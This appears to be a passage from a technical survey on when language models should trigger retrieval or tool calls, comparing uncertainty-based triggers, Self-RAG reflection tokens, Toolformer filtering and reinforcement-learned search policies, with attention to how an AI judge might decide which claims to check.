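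Rowen raised ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA from 61.4% to 75.6%, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 47.9% to 59.3%. Even after careful tuning, Rowen's detection of wrong answers was only 59.0% accurate on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA. Answers in different languages may disagree because of a bad translation, or because the model learned a fact in only one of the languages. Two models may also agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same misconception from similar web pages.

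### Thirty-five methods compared

Each of these systems did well in its developers' own tests. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods under the same conditions: eight recent systems and 27 standard uncertainty scores. All were tested with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets mostly need a single fact (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA), and three need several (2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. For the standard scores, a small classifier trained on other questions set the cutoff.

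The table gives simple averages of their results. Lexical similarity measures how much the words of several sampled answers overlap, and maximum entropy is the highest entropy of any single token. The number of calls is the average per question over all six sets.

| Policy | Accuracy, single fact | Accuracy, several facts | Retrieval calls | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 41.9% | 23.7% | 0 | 1.0 |
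| Always retrieve once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 49.2% | 29.5% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Maximum entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 29.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| SeaKR | 44.3% | 31.3% | 1.6 | 13 |
| Rowen (both checks) | 44.9% | 30.0% | 7.7 | 61 |
| Ideal trigger | 56.8% | 37.5% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

On single-fact questions, the two simple scores beat all four complex systems and needed far fewer calls. (For lexical similarity, sampling several answers seems to be counted as one call, which makes its count look too low compared with SeaKR's.) The simple scores did best on TriviaQA, where retrieving every time lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%. Using maximum entropy as the trigger raised accuracy to 65.0% while retrieving for only 22% of the questions.

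On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need several facts, the complex system DRAGIN got 45.6% right and maximum entropy, a simple score, got 37.6%. Given that gap, Moskvoretskii and colleagues are generous in describing the simple scores as comparable to the complex systems on such questions. The simple scores are checked only once per question, so they can't trigger a second search that builds on the first. They were also hardly selective, triggering retrieval on at least nine in ten of these questions.

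The ideal trigger retrieves exactly when the model would otherwise fail. Lexical similarity closed only about a ninth of the accuracy gap between always retrieving and this ideal. But even the ideal trigger makes many useless searches. Averaged over the six sets, the model failed without retrieval on 67% of the questions, and retrieval corrected its answer on only 14% of all questions, or about one in five of those it had failed. On MuSiQue, the model failed on 89% of the questions and retrieval corrected 6% of all questions. An AI judge that knew exactly which of its answers were wrong would therefore still need to know which of them a search could correct.

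Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each score separated questions the model could answer without help from those it couldn't. DRAGIN was among the most accurate systems, but its AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so its accuracy must come largely from searching several times with good queries. Average token entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74. SeaKR reached 0.64 to 0.78 on single-fact questions but only 0.37 to 0.56 on the others, so on one set its score tended to indicate more certainty when the model was wrong.

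These cutoffs don't transfer well between kinds of questions. When a classifier trained on one question set was used on another, the accuracy of the answers usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifier often became much worse at predicting which questions the model could answer without retrieval, and the number of retrieval calls changed most of all. An AI judge would probably need new cutoffs for new kinds of claims.

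There was less room to skip retrieval in a test on 1,659 real factual questions from users of a commercial system. Annotators rated the answers for usefulness from 0 to 1. The average was 0.442 without retrieval and 0.736 with retrieval for every question. An ideal trigger would have reached 0.743 while retrieving for only 48% of the questions. Using mean entropy as the trigger led to retrieval for 42% and an average of 0.601, little better than the roughly 0.57 expected from choosing the same number of questions at random. The triggers that kept average usefulness above 0.72 retrieved for at least 91%.

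### Larger models

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, tested an even simpler trigger on larger models. They let the model answer from memory and compute the normalised negative log-likelihood,

u = −(1/T) log P(answer | question),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. (This u is a score, not the chance of error in the checking rule.) It averages the doubt over all the tokens, whereas FLARE looks for the single worst one. The system retrieves if u is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 is very strict, because an answer passes only if its tokens have a typical probability (their geometric mean) of at least 99%.

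The table shows the share of exactly right answers, averaged over five question sets, with the share of questions that triggered retrieval in brackets.

| Model | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.005 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8% | 35.8% | 37.9% (92.4%) | 37.8% (87.0%) | 37.8% (83.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.9% | 38.8% | 40.3% (83.5%) | 40.5% (75.0%) | 40.3% (70.5%) |

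Chen and colleagues also changed the search, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the gain over always retrieving. Their system searches with both the question and a passage the model drafts, and keeps the documents that fit both. All three thresholds use the same search method, so comparing them isolates the trigger. With the larger model, the share of retrievals skipped was 13 percentage points higher at the loosest threshold than at the strictest, with no loss of accuracy.

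Asking the model whether it needed to search worked much worse for the smaller model. The 7B model asked for retrieval on 0.1% of the questions, so its accuracy was almost the same as with no retrieval. The 72B model asked for it on 51.4%, and its accuracy was 38.5%, almost as high as with retrieval on every question.

Averaging makes a single uncertain token count for less in a longer answer. In a four-token answer where one token has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.99, u is about 0.14. In a 20-token answer with the same uncertain token, u falls to 0.035. When a judge writes a long critique, u could therefore be low even if the judge is unsure about the one fact that decides the verdict.

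Chen and colleagues also derive a version of the checking rule for when checking uses no resources. They write the chance of a right answer after retrieval as the chance of finding the right passage times the chance of answering correctly from it. Their trigger estimates only the model's chance of answering correctly from memory, not either of those two chances.

### Retrieval during long reasoning

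Reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, are a poor fit for the older triggers. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, note that these chains can run to 25,000 tokens, so searching at every sentence is too slow, and that some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. Their system divides the chain into steps of about 127 tokens on average and scores each step by a weighted sum of three signals:

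- the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that its current conclusion is correct;
- how unevenly the document collection covers the people, places and other names in the step;
- how far three alternative continuations disagree, which the system checks only at critical steps.

A small trained network then decides whether to search, so this method does require training. On MuSiQue, it reached an F1 of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question. IRCoT, an older method that searches after every sentence, reached 65.4 with 3.4 searches.

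The second signal comes from the document collection, so, like popularity, it can flag a doubtful claim even when the model is confident. But a high score may also mean the collection has little on the subject, in which case a search is likely to fail. Guo and colleagues partly address this by fitting the weights to how much retrieval helped on past questions.

Stated confidence predicted errors fairly well in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.83 for open models on Natural Questions. But when Lin and colleagues followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A judge working through a long recording or a large program is more like these agents than like a model answering trivia.

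Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to remove the delay caused by retrieval by running the search while the model keeps writing. They train a small network to predict a rise in entropy 8 to 16 tokens before it happens, so that the search can start early. This cut the total time by up to 43.5% and the number of retrievals by 31%, with answer quality within 1% of a system that stops to search. They labelled their training examples by answering each question with and without retrieval, so the network learns from the benefit of a search as well as from the model's uncertainty.

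### What accuracy on question sets can show

Question sets are good for testing whether a trigger avoids harmful searches and how many calls it saves at a given accuracy. They are less useful for showing why one system beats another, because accuracy depends on the query, the search engine and the number of searches as well as the trigger. This is how DRAGIN could do so well with almost no ability to rank.

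Nearly every question in these sets has a short answer that someone can look up, usually in Wikipedia. Few involve claims like the one about the neighbour's dog, which no search could settle, so triggering a search whenever the model is unsure does little harm. Results on more open questions are weaker. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain from FLARE on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and Yao and colleagues tested SeaKR mainly on short answers.

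Question sets also count every error equally, which favours triggers with a single cutoff, so they can't show whether a trigger would direct checks to the claims that matter most. Suppose two triggers each leave ten errors in a hundred verdicts, one on obscure dates and the other on drug doses. Both score 90%, but with the losses assumed earlier, the total loss is 50 for the dates and 2,000 for the doses.

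## Reflection tokens and other triggers learned in training

Developers can also train a model to produce a trigger, instead of reading one from the probabilities it already computes. Depending on the training examples or rewards, the trigger may respond to the model's own chance of error, to the type of question, or to how much a search usually helps.

### Self-RAG

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, introduced reflection tokens, special output symbols that a model emits in the same way as words. Self-RAG has four types:

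| Token | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether to fetch passages now | Yes, no, or keep using the last passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage is useful for the request | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up what the model wrote | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is helpful, true or not | 1 to 5 |

The training has four steps:

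1. GPT-4 labels a sample of requests and answers, roughly 4,000 to 19,000 for each type of token.
2. A smaller model, the critic, learns to reproduce these labels. It matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieve labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels.
3. The critic adds tokens to about 146,000 training examples, and a search engine adds passages where the critic calls for them.
4. The final model, a Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, learns to predict both the text and the tokens, so it no longer needs the critic.

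When the finished model answers a request, it works one sentence at a time and retrieves if

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ.

Asai and colleagues set the retrieval threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks. If "yes" has a probability of 0.15 and "no" 0.45, "yes" has 0.25 of their combined probability, so the model retrieves even though "no" is three times as likely. A user can raise δ to reduce the number of searches without retraining the model.

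After a retrieval, the model writes a candidate sentence from each passage and scores it. The score is the sum of the sentence's probability, its relevance, its support and half its usefulness. Relevance is the probability of "relevant", and support is the probability of "fully" plus half that of "partially". Usefulness is an average rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Suppose two candidates are equally probable and both have a relevance of 0.9. One has a support of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.5, so its tokens add 1.95. The other has a support of 0.4 and a usefulness of 0.8, so its tokens add 1.70. The model keeps the first, which is better supported by its passage.

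PubHealth, which asks a model to decide whether claims about public health are true, was the test closest to a judge's work. The 7B version of Self-RAG got 72.4% right. A Llama 2 model trained on the same answers, but without the tokens and passages, got 64.3% with retrieved passages at test time. ChatGPT got 70.1% from memory and only 54.7% with retrieved passages. On PopQA questions about very obscure subjects, Self-RAG got 54.9% and the comparison model got 48.7%. But on TriviaQA, ChatGPT got 74.3% from memory, while even the 13B version of Self-RAG got only 69.3%.

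Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy fell when they trained the model without passages or without the critic's tokens. It also fell sharply on two of the question sets when the model always used the search engine's top passage. This last test changes which passages the model uses as well as when it retrieves, so it doesn't isolate the trigger. Raising δ isolates it by making the model retrieve less often. This lowered accuracy slightly on PubHealth and more on PopQA, but they didn't compare it with skipping the same number of searches at random. The results are therefore better evidence for the tokens that grade passages than for the one that triggers retrieval.

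The grading tokens can also be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, and answered "Sam Harris". It marked the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. A judge that made the same mistake would attach a citation to a wrong verdict.

### What the retrieve token predicts

The labels used to train the retrieve token have little to do with doubt, although the token looks like an expression of it. To get the labels, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response. One worked example in their prompt is the question "What is the capital of France?", which is labelled "yes" because documents can help even though the fact is widely known. Another is a request for the area of a circle with a radius of 4, which is labelled "no" because a search is unlikely to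 find a document with that exact answer.

GPT-4 therefore labelled the kind of request, without information about which questions the smaller Llama 2 model could answer. A model that learns from these labels should retrieve for the capital of France question even when its confidence is high, and should not retrieve for the circle question even if it is bad at arithmetic. In the checking rule's terms, the label is closer to checkability than to need, because it depends on whether documents are likely to help.

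A second prompt covers sentences in the middle of an answer. The question is whether the evidence already retrieved fully verifies the sentence or more verification is needed. Subjective statements and common sense need no further verification. A judge could use this question to pick out claims worth checking, but the question still doesn't account for the chance that a claim is false.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how well Self-RAG's retrieval requests identify wrong answers. Self-RAG was wrong on 86% of the questions for which it requested retrieval and on 75% of the others. These requests carry some information about errors, but a judge that relied on them would leave many wrong verdicts unchecked.

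### Toolformer keeps only the calls that help

Toolformer's training examples came from a test of whether each tool call had helped. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a language model insert possible calls into ordinary web text, such as a calculator call before a percentage. They ran every call and kept it only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁺ is the model's loss on the following text when it is given the call and its result. The loss is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability. L⁻ is the lower of the model's losses with no call and with the call but no result. Both losses count only the next five tokens, and the first has a third of the total weight.

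One of their examples is "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 without the calculator and 0.9 with it, and the other tokens' probabilities don't change. The loss falls by ln(0.9/0.05)/3, or about 0.96, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5. If the model had already given "29" a probability of 0.6 without the calculator, the loss would fall by only 0.14 and the filter would discard the call.

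The filter therefore measures the benefit of a call, which requires both that the model needed help and that the tool supplied it. It also catches confident errors, which an entropy trigger would miss. If the model confidently predicts "35" when the answer is "29", it gives "29" a low probability, so the calculator's result lowers the loss a great deal.

The filter relies on the web text being correct, though. If the text contains a false date, a correct search result makes the false date harder to predict, so the filter discards the call. A developer adapting this method to judges could avoid the problem by using claims with known answers and keeping the checks that make the right verdict more likely.

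The filter kept about 52,000 examples with calls to a question-answering tool at τ = 0.5, but only about 5,000 at τ = 2. The finished model still called the tool on 98.1% of the statements in LAMA, a test in which it completes statements that lack a fact. This was partly because Schick and colleagues made the model start a call whenever the symbol for one was among its ten most likely next tokens. A trigger trained on the benefit of calls can therefore fire almost every time if the threshold for using it is low enough. The calls raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points over the best model of the same size without tools.

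### Training a model to state its doubt

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to express uncertainty directly. In this method, a model tries many answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The researchers tested two kinds of signal.

The first is a stated confidence p after the answer. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

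q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and only 0.40 by stating 1, so honest confidence pays best. Training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. Before training, the model had stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers. Afterwards it did so for 3.9%.

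The second signal is a marker that the model writes mid-reasoning when it is unsure of a fact. The reward for a right answer is 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, and q is the probability that the answer is right, the average reward is 3.5q with the marker and 5q − 2(1 − q) without it. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.57, so using the marker gives a higher average reward when the chance of error is above about 43%.

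These rewards set the model's threshold for using the marker, and a developer can change it. If a wrong answer without the marker earned −20 instead of −2, using the marker would earn a higher reward on average whenever the chance of error was above 7%. That threshold would suit a judge of drug doses. But training with one set of rewards gives one threshold for all claims, so a judge that handled both doses and dates would need rewards that varied with the stakes.

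Guo and colleagues then used both signals to trigger a single retrieval on 500 questions from each of five sets:

| Method | Exactly right | Questions that triggered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 28.4% | 100% |
| FLARE | 20.8% | 99.0% |
| DRAGIN | 32.7% | 76.8% |
| Self-RAG 13B | 8.8% | 29.5% |
| Trained confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

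The model needed training to use these triggers well. When Guo and colleagues asked the untrained model for a confidence score, it triggered retrieval on 13.1% of questions, compared with 3.5% when they asked for a marker. In both cases it did worse than with no retrieval.

The gap between the trained models and the others probably overstates how good the triggers are. Self-RAG scored only 6.4% on TriviaQA here, compared with 69.3% in its developers' tests, which accepted any response containing the right answer. Exact matching probably rejected many correct answers because they were inside longer sentences.

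Better-timed retrieval alone also can't explain the trained models' high scores. On Natural Questions, the model with trained confidence got 52.4% right and retrieved for 25% of questions, while the model that never retrieved got 29.2%. If both models would have given the same answers without retrieval, retrieval must have corrected the answers to at least 93% of the questions that triggered it. That is hard to believe, because retrieving for every question lowered accuracy to 25.4%. Training must also have improved the answers in another way, perhaps by teaching the model to finish in the required format. The model wrote a proper final answer line only 58.9% of the time before marker training, and almost always afterwards. A fairer test would compare each trained model with the same model retrieving for every question.

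A direct measure of how well the signals find errors is more convincing. Among the answers the marker flagged, 80% were wrong, compared with 28% of those it didn't flag. The published figures for the marker are slightly inconsistent, but the gap is large on any reading. For FLARE the shares were 74% and 70%, so its trigger barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. For a simple classifier that read the untrained model's internal states, the shares were 89% and 35%. Much of the information about errors therefore seems to exist before any training, and the training makes the model express it.

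### Need is readable before the model answers

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) provides more evidence of this. It introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 environments covering three reasons to use a tool: a calculation may be too large, a fact may be unfamiliar, or a procedure may have too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented event that no model can have read about.

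By default, models called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve without help. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For Qwen3 4B, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool sometimes sharply lowered accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call.

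Sun and colleagues then ran each task without tools and counted it as needing them if the model failed. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from the model's internal state just before it started to answer. On new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models.

To act on this, they had the probe choose the first sentence of the response, either a statement that the model could solve the task directly or one that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The best prompt with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%.

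The need for a tool is probably easier to predict in this benchmark than it would be for a judge. A trillion-scale multiplication looks hard and an invented name looks unfamiliar, so the probe may partly be recognising types of task. It does more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, since its AUROC within the medium tasks alone was still 0.83 to 0.91. Every environment also comes with a tool made for its tasks, so needing a tool and benefiting from one are nearly the same thing. The benchmark has no case like the neighbour's dog, where the judge needs help that no tool can give.

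### Models act on doubt better than they report it

Even if a model does not notice its own mistakes as it reasons, its internal state may show, before it answers, that it needs retrieval or a tool call. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) distinguishes between noticing an error and responding to doubt. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after every step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first wrong step in 2,017 failed solutions.

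Stated confidence was almost useless for finding these steps. It averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first error. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 among steps at the same position in a solution. Confidence fell by ten points or more at only 8.7% of errors for Llama 3.1 8B, and at no more than 1.6% for the other three models.

Theron next cut each solution off at the wrong step, replaced the model's confidence with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model still reached the right answer.

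| Model | After "95%" | After "10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% |

All four models recovered more often, even though the low confidence score did not identify what went wrong. Adding an instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence was below 50% raised Phi-4's recovery rate to 38.5%.

When the step was correct, the same number lowered accuracy. Llama then reached the right answer 68.8% of the time after "10%" and 81.8% after "95%". With the instruction to re-examine, the loss grew to 22.8 points. Injected doubt therefore helps only when the chance that a flagged step is wrong exceeds h/(r + h), where r is the gain in accuracy when the step is wrong and h is the loss when it is correct. For Llama without the extra instruction, this threshold is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For Mistral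 with the instruction it is 81%, and for Phi-4 about 21%.

These were small models without the confidence training that Guo and colleagues used, so newer or specially trained judges may detect more of their own errors. Theron's results suggest that the doubt can come from outside the judge. A separate program that flags doubtful steps could prompt a judge to reconsider, if its flags are right often enough.

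### The reward decides what a learned trigger tracks

Many recent systems use reinforcement learning to learn when to search, without an explicit uncertainty signal. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told a model in its prompt that it could search if it lacked some knowledge. But the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, regardless of how many searches the model made.

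Search-R1's search behavior came from its reward rather than its prompt. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a 7B version searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. Zeng and colleagues predicted this bias for rewards that leave out cost.

The obvious remedy is to penalize searches. Lin and colleagues tried giving a right answer a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer 0. They also built AdaSearch, which first trains the model to answer both with and without search. It then labels each training question by whether the model answers it correctly from memory at least half the time, and trains the model to predict that label. The table gives average results for a 3B Qwen2.5 model on seven question sets.

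| Training | Exactly right | Searches skipped when memory was enough | Skipped searches that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0% | – |
| Charge per search | 33.2% | 76.8% | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 68.8% | 45.1% |

Skipping a search is safe if the model can answer from memory, but the penalty, though small, made the model skip many searches it needed. An ideal reasoner would make a search under this penalty if it raised the chance of a right answer by at least about a twentieth of what that chance was without the search. The model seems to have learned to avoid searching in general, which is simpler than learning when a search is needed. AdaSearch's labels record whether a search is needed, and its decisions were better. Even so, more than half of the searches it skipped were on questions it couldn't answer from memory.

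*SAAS* (2026) also tries to match searches to need, by penalising them only on questions that the model can answer without searching, and only when the final answer is fully correct. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead rewards each tool call, up to 30, as long as the answer earns some credit. That may suit research questions where the first few searches often fail, but it teaches a model to search longer whether or not it is uncertain.

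Other rewards depend on whether the tool helps. *CoBRA* (2026) has the model attempt each question both with and without a tool call at the start, and uses the difference in reward to train the decision to call. *ToolVision* (2026) gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where right answers are common with the tool and rare without it. *TACO* (2026) compares the model's answers before and after a call. The call's value is positive if it corrects a wrong answer, negative if it makes a right answer wrong, and zero if the answer's correctness doesn't change.

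TACO measures the checking rule's u − e on one question at a time. A judge would earn no credit for looking up the contested interpretation if its verdict was just as likely to be wrong afterwards, however unsure it had been. But it would earn the same credit for correcting a date as for correcting a drug dose. To teach a judge to check doses more readily, a developer would have to multiply the reward by the loss from a wrong verdict, and so would need to estimate that loss for every claim in the training set.

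## Experiments that compare the same item with and without a check

Because a log records each item either with a search or without one, researchers can measure the benefit of a check only by running the same item both ways. Each item then belongs to one of four groups:

| Without the check | With the check | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | None |
| Wrong | Right | Rescue |
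| Right | Wrong | Harm |

In the checking rule, u is the share of items wrong without the check and e is the share wrong with it. Items wrong both ways count in both shares and cancel out, so u − e is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. Every item that starts out wrong needs a check, but only the rescued ones benefit from it. Researchers can therefore use the four groups to test whether uncertainty predicts benefit or only need.

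### One model, two sources of evidence

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions with two sources of evidence. One was a small pool of passages that came with each question and usually contained the answer. The other was an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table compares the model's answers from memory with its answers after reading five passages.

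| Questions | Source | Right from memory | Right with passages | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Natural Questions | Pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |

The model's need and its confidence before retrieval are the same for both sources, because neither depends on the passages. But on TriviaQA, passages from the pools raised accuracy by 30 points, while passages from Wikipedia raised it by 1.4 points. No measure of the model's own uncertainty could predict that difference. If a developer moved a judge to a worse search engine, the judge would be just as unsure and would search just as often, but its searches would help much less.

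The rescue and harm rates also limit what a trigger can achieve. A perfect trigger keeps every rescue and avoids every harm. Its lead over always searching equals the harm rate, and its lead over never searching equals the rescue rate, so its lead over the better of those policies is the smaller of the two rates. On TriviaQA that is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 with Wikipedia. A judge with a reliable source and enough money to check everything has little to gain from a trigger.

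### Seven models and their own decisions

*To Call or Not to Call* applies the same design to seven models, two tools (web search and a calculator) and six tasks. Each model did every task without the tool, with a forced call, and with the freedom to decide whether to call. The researchers then computed a best score in hindsight by taking the better of the first two outcomes for each item.

In the entity task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other named things from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and looked them up, and the score is the share it found correct. The table shows four of the seven models and gives, in brackets, the share of items on which each one searched.

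| Model | Never search | Always search | Own decision | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Search made little difference to GPT-5.5's average scores. Judging by the hindsight score, it seems to have helped on many items and hurt on many others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to search, it achieved none of the available gain.

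Some of that gain is probably luck. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between runs, and taking the better of two varying answers raises the score even if the search does nothing. Two independent attempts that were each right 85% of the time would include at least one right answer 98% of the time. Real attempts at the same item are much less independent, but only a second run without search would show how much of the gain search explains.

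On 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces a certain tea, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. Searching changed 11% of the answers from wrong to right and 19% from right to wrong. When the model could choose whether to search, it searched on 49% of the questions and its accuracy was 66%. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may have made the tools look worse than they are, since a model needs tokens to work through what it has found.

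The researchers sorted GPT-OSS-120B's entity scores into three bands (up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9). They treated every item scoring 0.9 or below as needing a search.

| Score without search | Items | Moved up a band or more | Stayed | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle band (in need) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
| Top band | 150 | – | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |

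Searching for every item improved 154 answers and worsened 56. Searching only where it was needed would have kept every improvement and avoided 48 of the 56 losses, so knowing which items need a search helps a lot. But more than half of those searches would still not have improved the answer. The 44% is probably somewhat too high because items picked for low scores tend to do better on any second attempt, and the 32% is probably somewhat too high because items picked for high scores tend to do worse.

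One of the harmful searches was for "Sky Blue". Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The model then wrote about the clubs instead and got some of it wrong, and its score fell to 0.58.

In a repeat of the entity task with Perplexity as the search engine instead of the original one, GPT-OSS-120B chose to search on 144 of the 500 items. Searching improved its answer on 79 of those (55%), and would have improved it on 94 of the 356 items where the model didn't search (26%). The model's decisions were clearly better than chance, but it missed more useful searches than it made.

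The calculator tasks show that even an error-free tool doesn't guarantee a benefit. On chains of multiplications, a calculator raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 42% to 100%. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 17% to zero, because it often failed to work the calculator into its answer. A judge that writes bad search queries or misreads the results would have the same problem, even when it needed help.

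### Why need is easier to predict than benefit

*To Call or Not to Call* also trained small neural networks to predict need and benefit from a model's internal state after it had read the question. The table gives the average AUROC for the six open models on the three search tasks.

| Task | Predicting need | Predicting benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Questions from real users | 0.60 | 0.57 |
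| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 |

For GPT-OSS-120B on the entity task, the figures were 0.78 for need and 0.69 for benefit. Benefit was therefore predictable, but less strongly than need and less consistently across models. Some of the success at predicting benefit must come from predicting need, since an answer that is already right can't be corrected. On the short factual questions, need and benefit were about equally predictable, perhaps because a search usually finds the answer if the model doesn't know it.

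A model's internal state can contain signs of whether it knows a subject, but not the results of a search that hasn't happened. When GPT-OSS-120B read "Sky Blue", its state may have shown that it knew the colour well, but it couldn't have shown that the search engine would return football clubs. Adding a description of the tool to the predictor's input didn't reliably help. The description explains what a search engine does in general, but the predictor would need to know what the engine will return for this query and how well the model will use it.

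Even the predictions of whether a tool was needed were much weaker than on the When2Tool benchmark. In that benchmark, tasks that needed a tool looked different from those that didn't, but questions and names from real users give fewer clues.

Predicted need was still useful for allocating a limited number of searches. When searches were capped at 40% of the entities, five of the six open models scored 2 to 5 points higher if the entities with the highest predicted need were searched than if the models decided for themselves. The sixth did equally well either way. The comparison favours the predictor, because a model's own calls were counted in the order it made them until the budget ran out, with no attempt to pick the best ones.

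Calling a tool based on need alone can lower accuracy, as it did for Mistral 3.1 24B on word problems with large numbers. The model got 52% right without a calculator and 28% when it had to use one. When it could choose, it almost never called the calculator and got 51% right. When the predictor of need sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, accuracy fell to 43%. The model did need help with many of these problems, but its use of this calculator made the results worse.

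### How well confidence predicts benefit

Most triggers use the model's confidence rather than a trained predictor. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) measured how well stated confidence predicts the benefit of retrieval in three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 3,000 questions from six sets, once from memory and once with up to five retrieved passages. In a separate step, each model gave a provisional answer with a confidence score.

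Retrieval improved the answer in 35% of cases, and low confidence identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.63. That is better than chance, but a judge that used low confidence to decide when to search would still run many unnecessary searches and skip many useful ones.

Sah and colleagues then retrieved only when confidence was below a cutoff. The average F1 was 40.1 without retrieval, 46.7 with retrieval for every question and 48.3 with the cutoff. Retrieving for the same number of questions chosen at random would have given 45.9, and taking the better result for each question, with or without retrieval, would have given 52.3.

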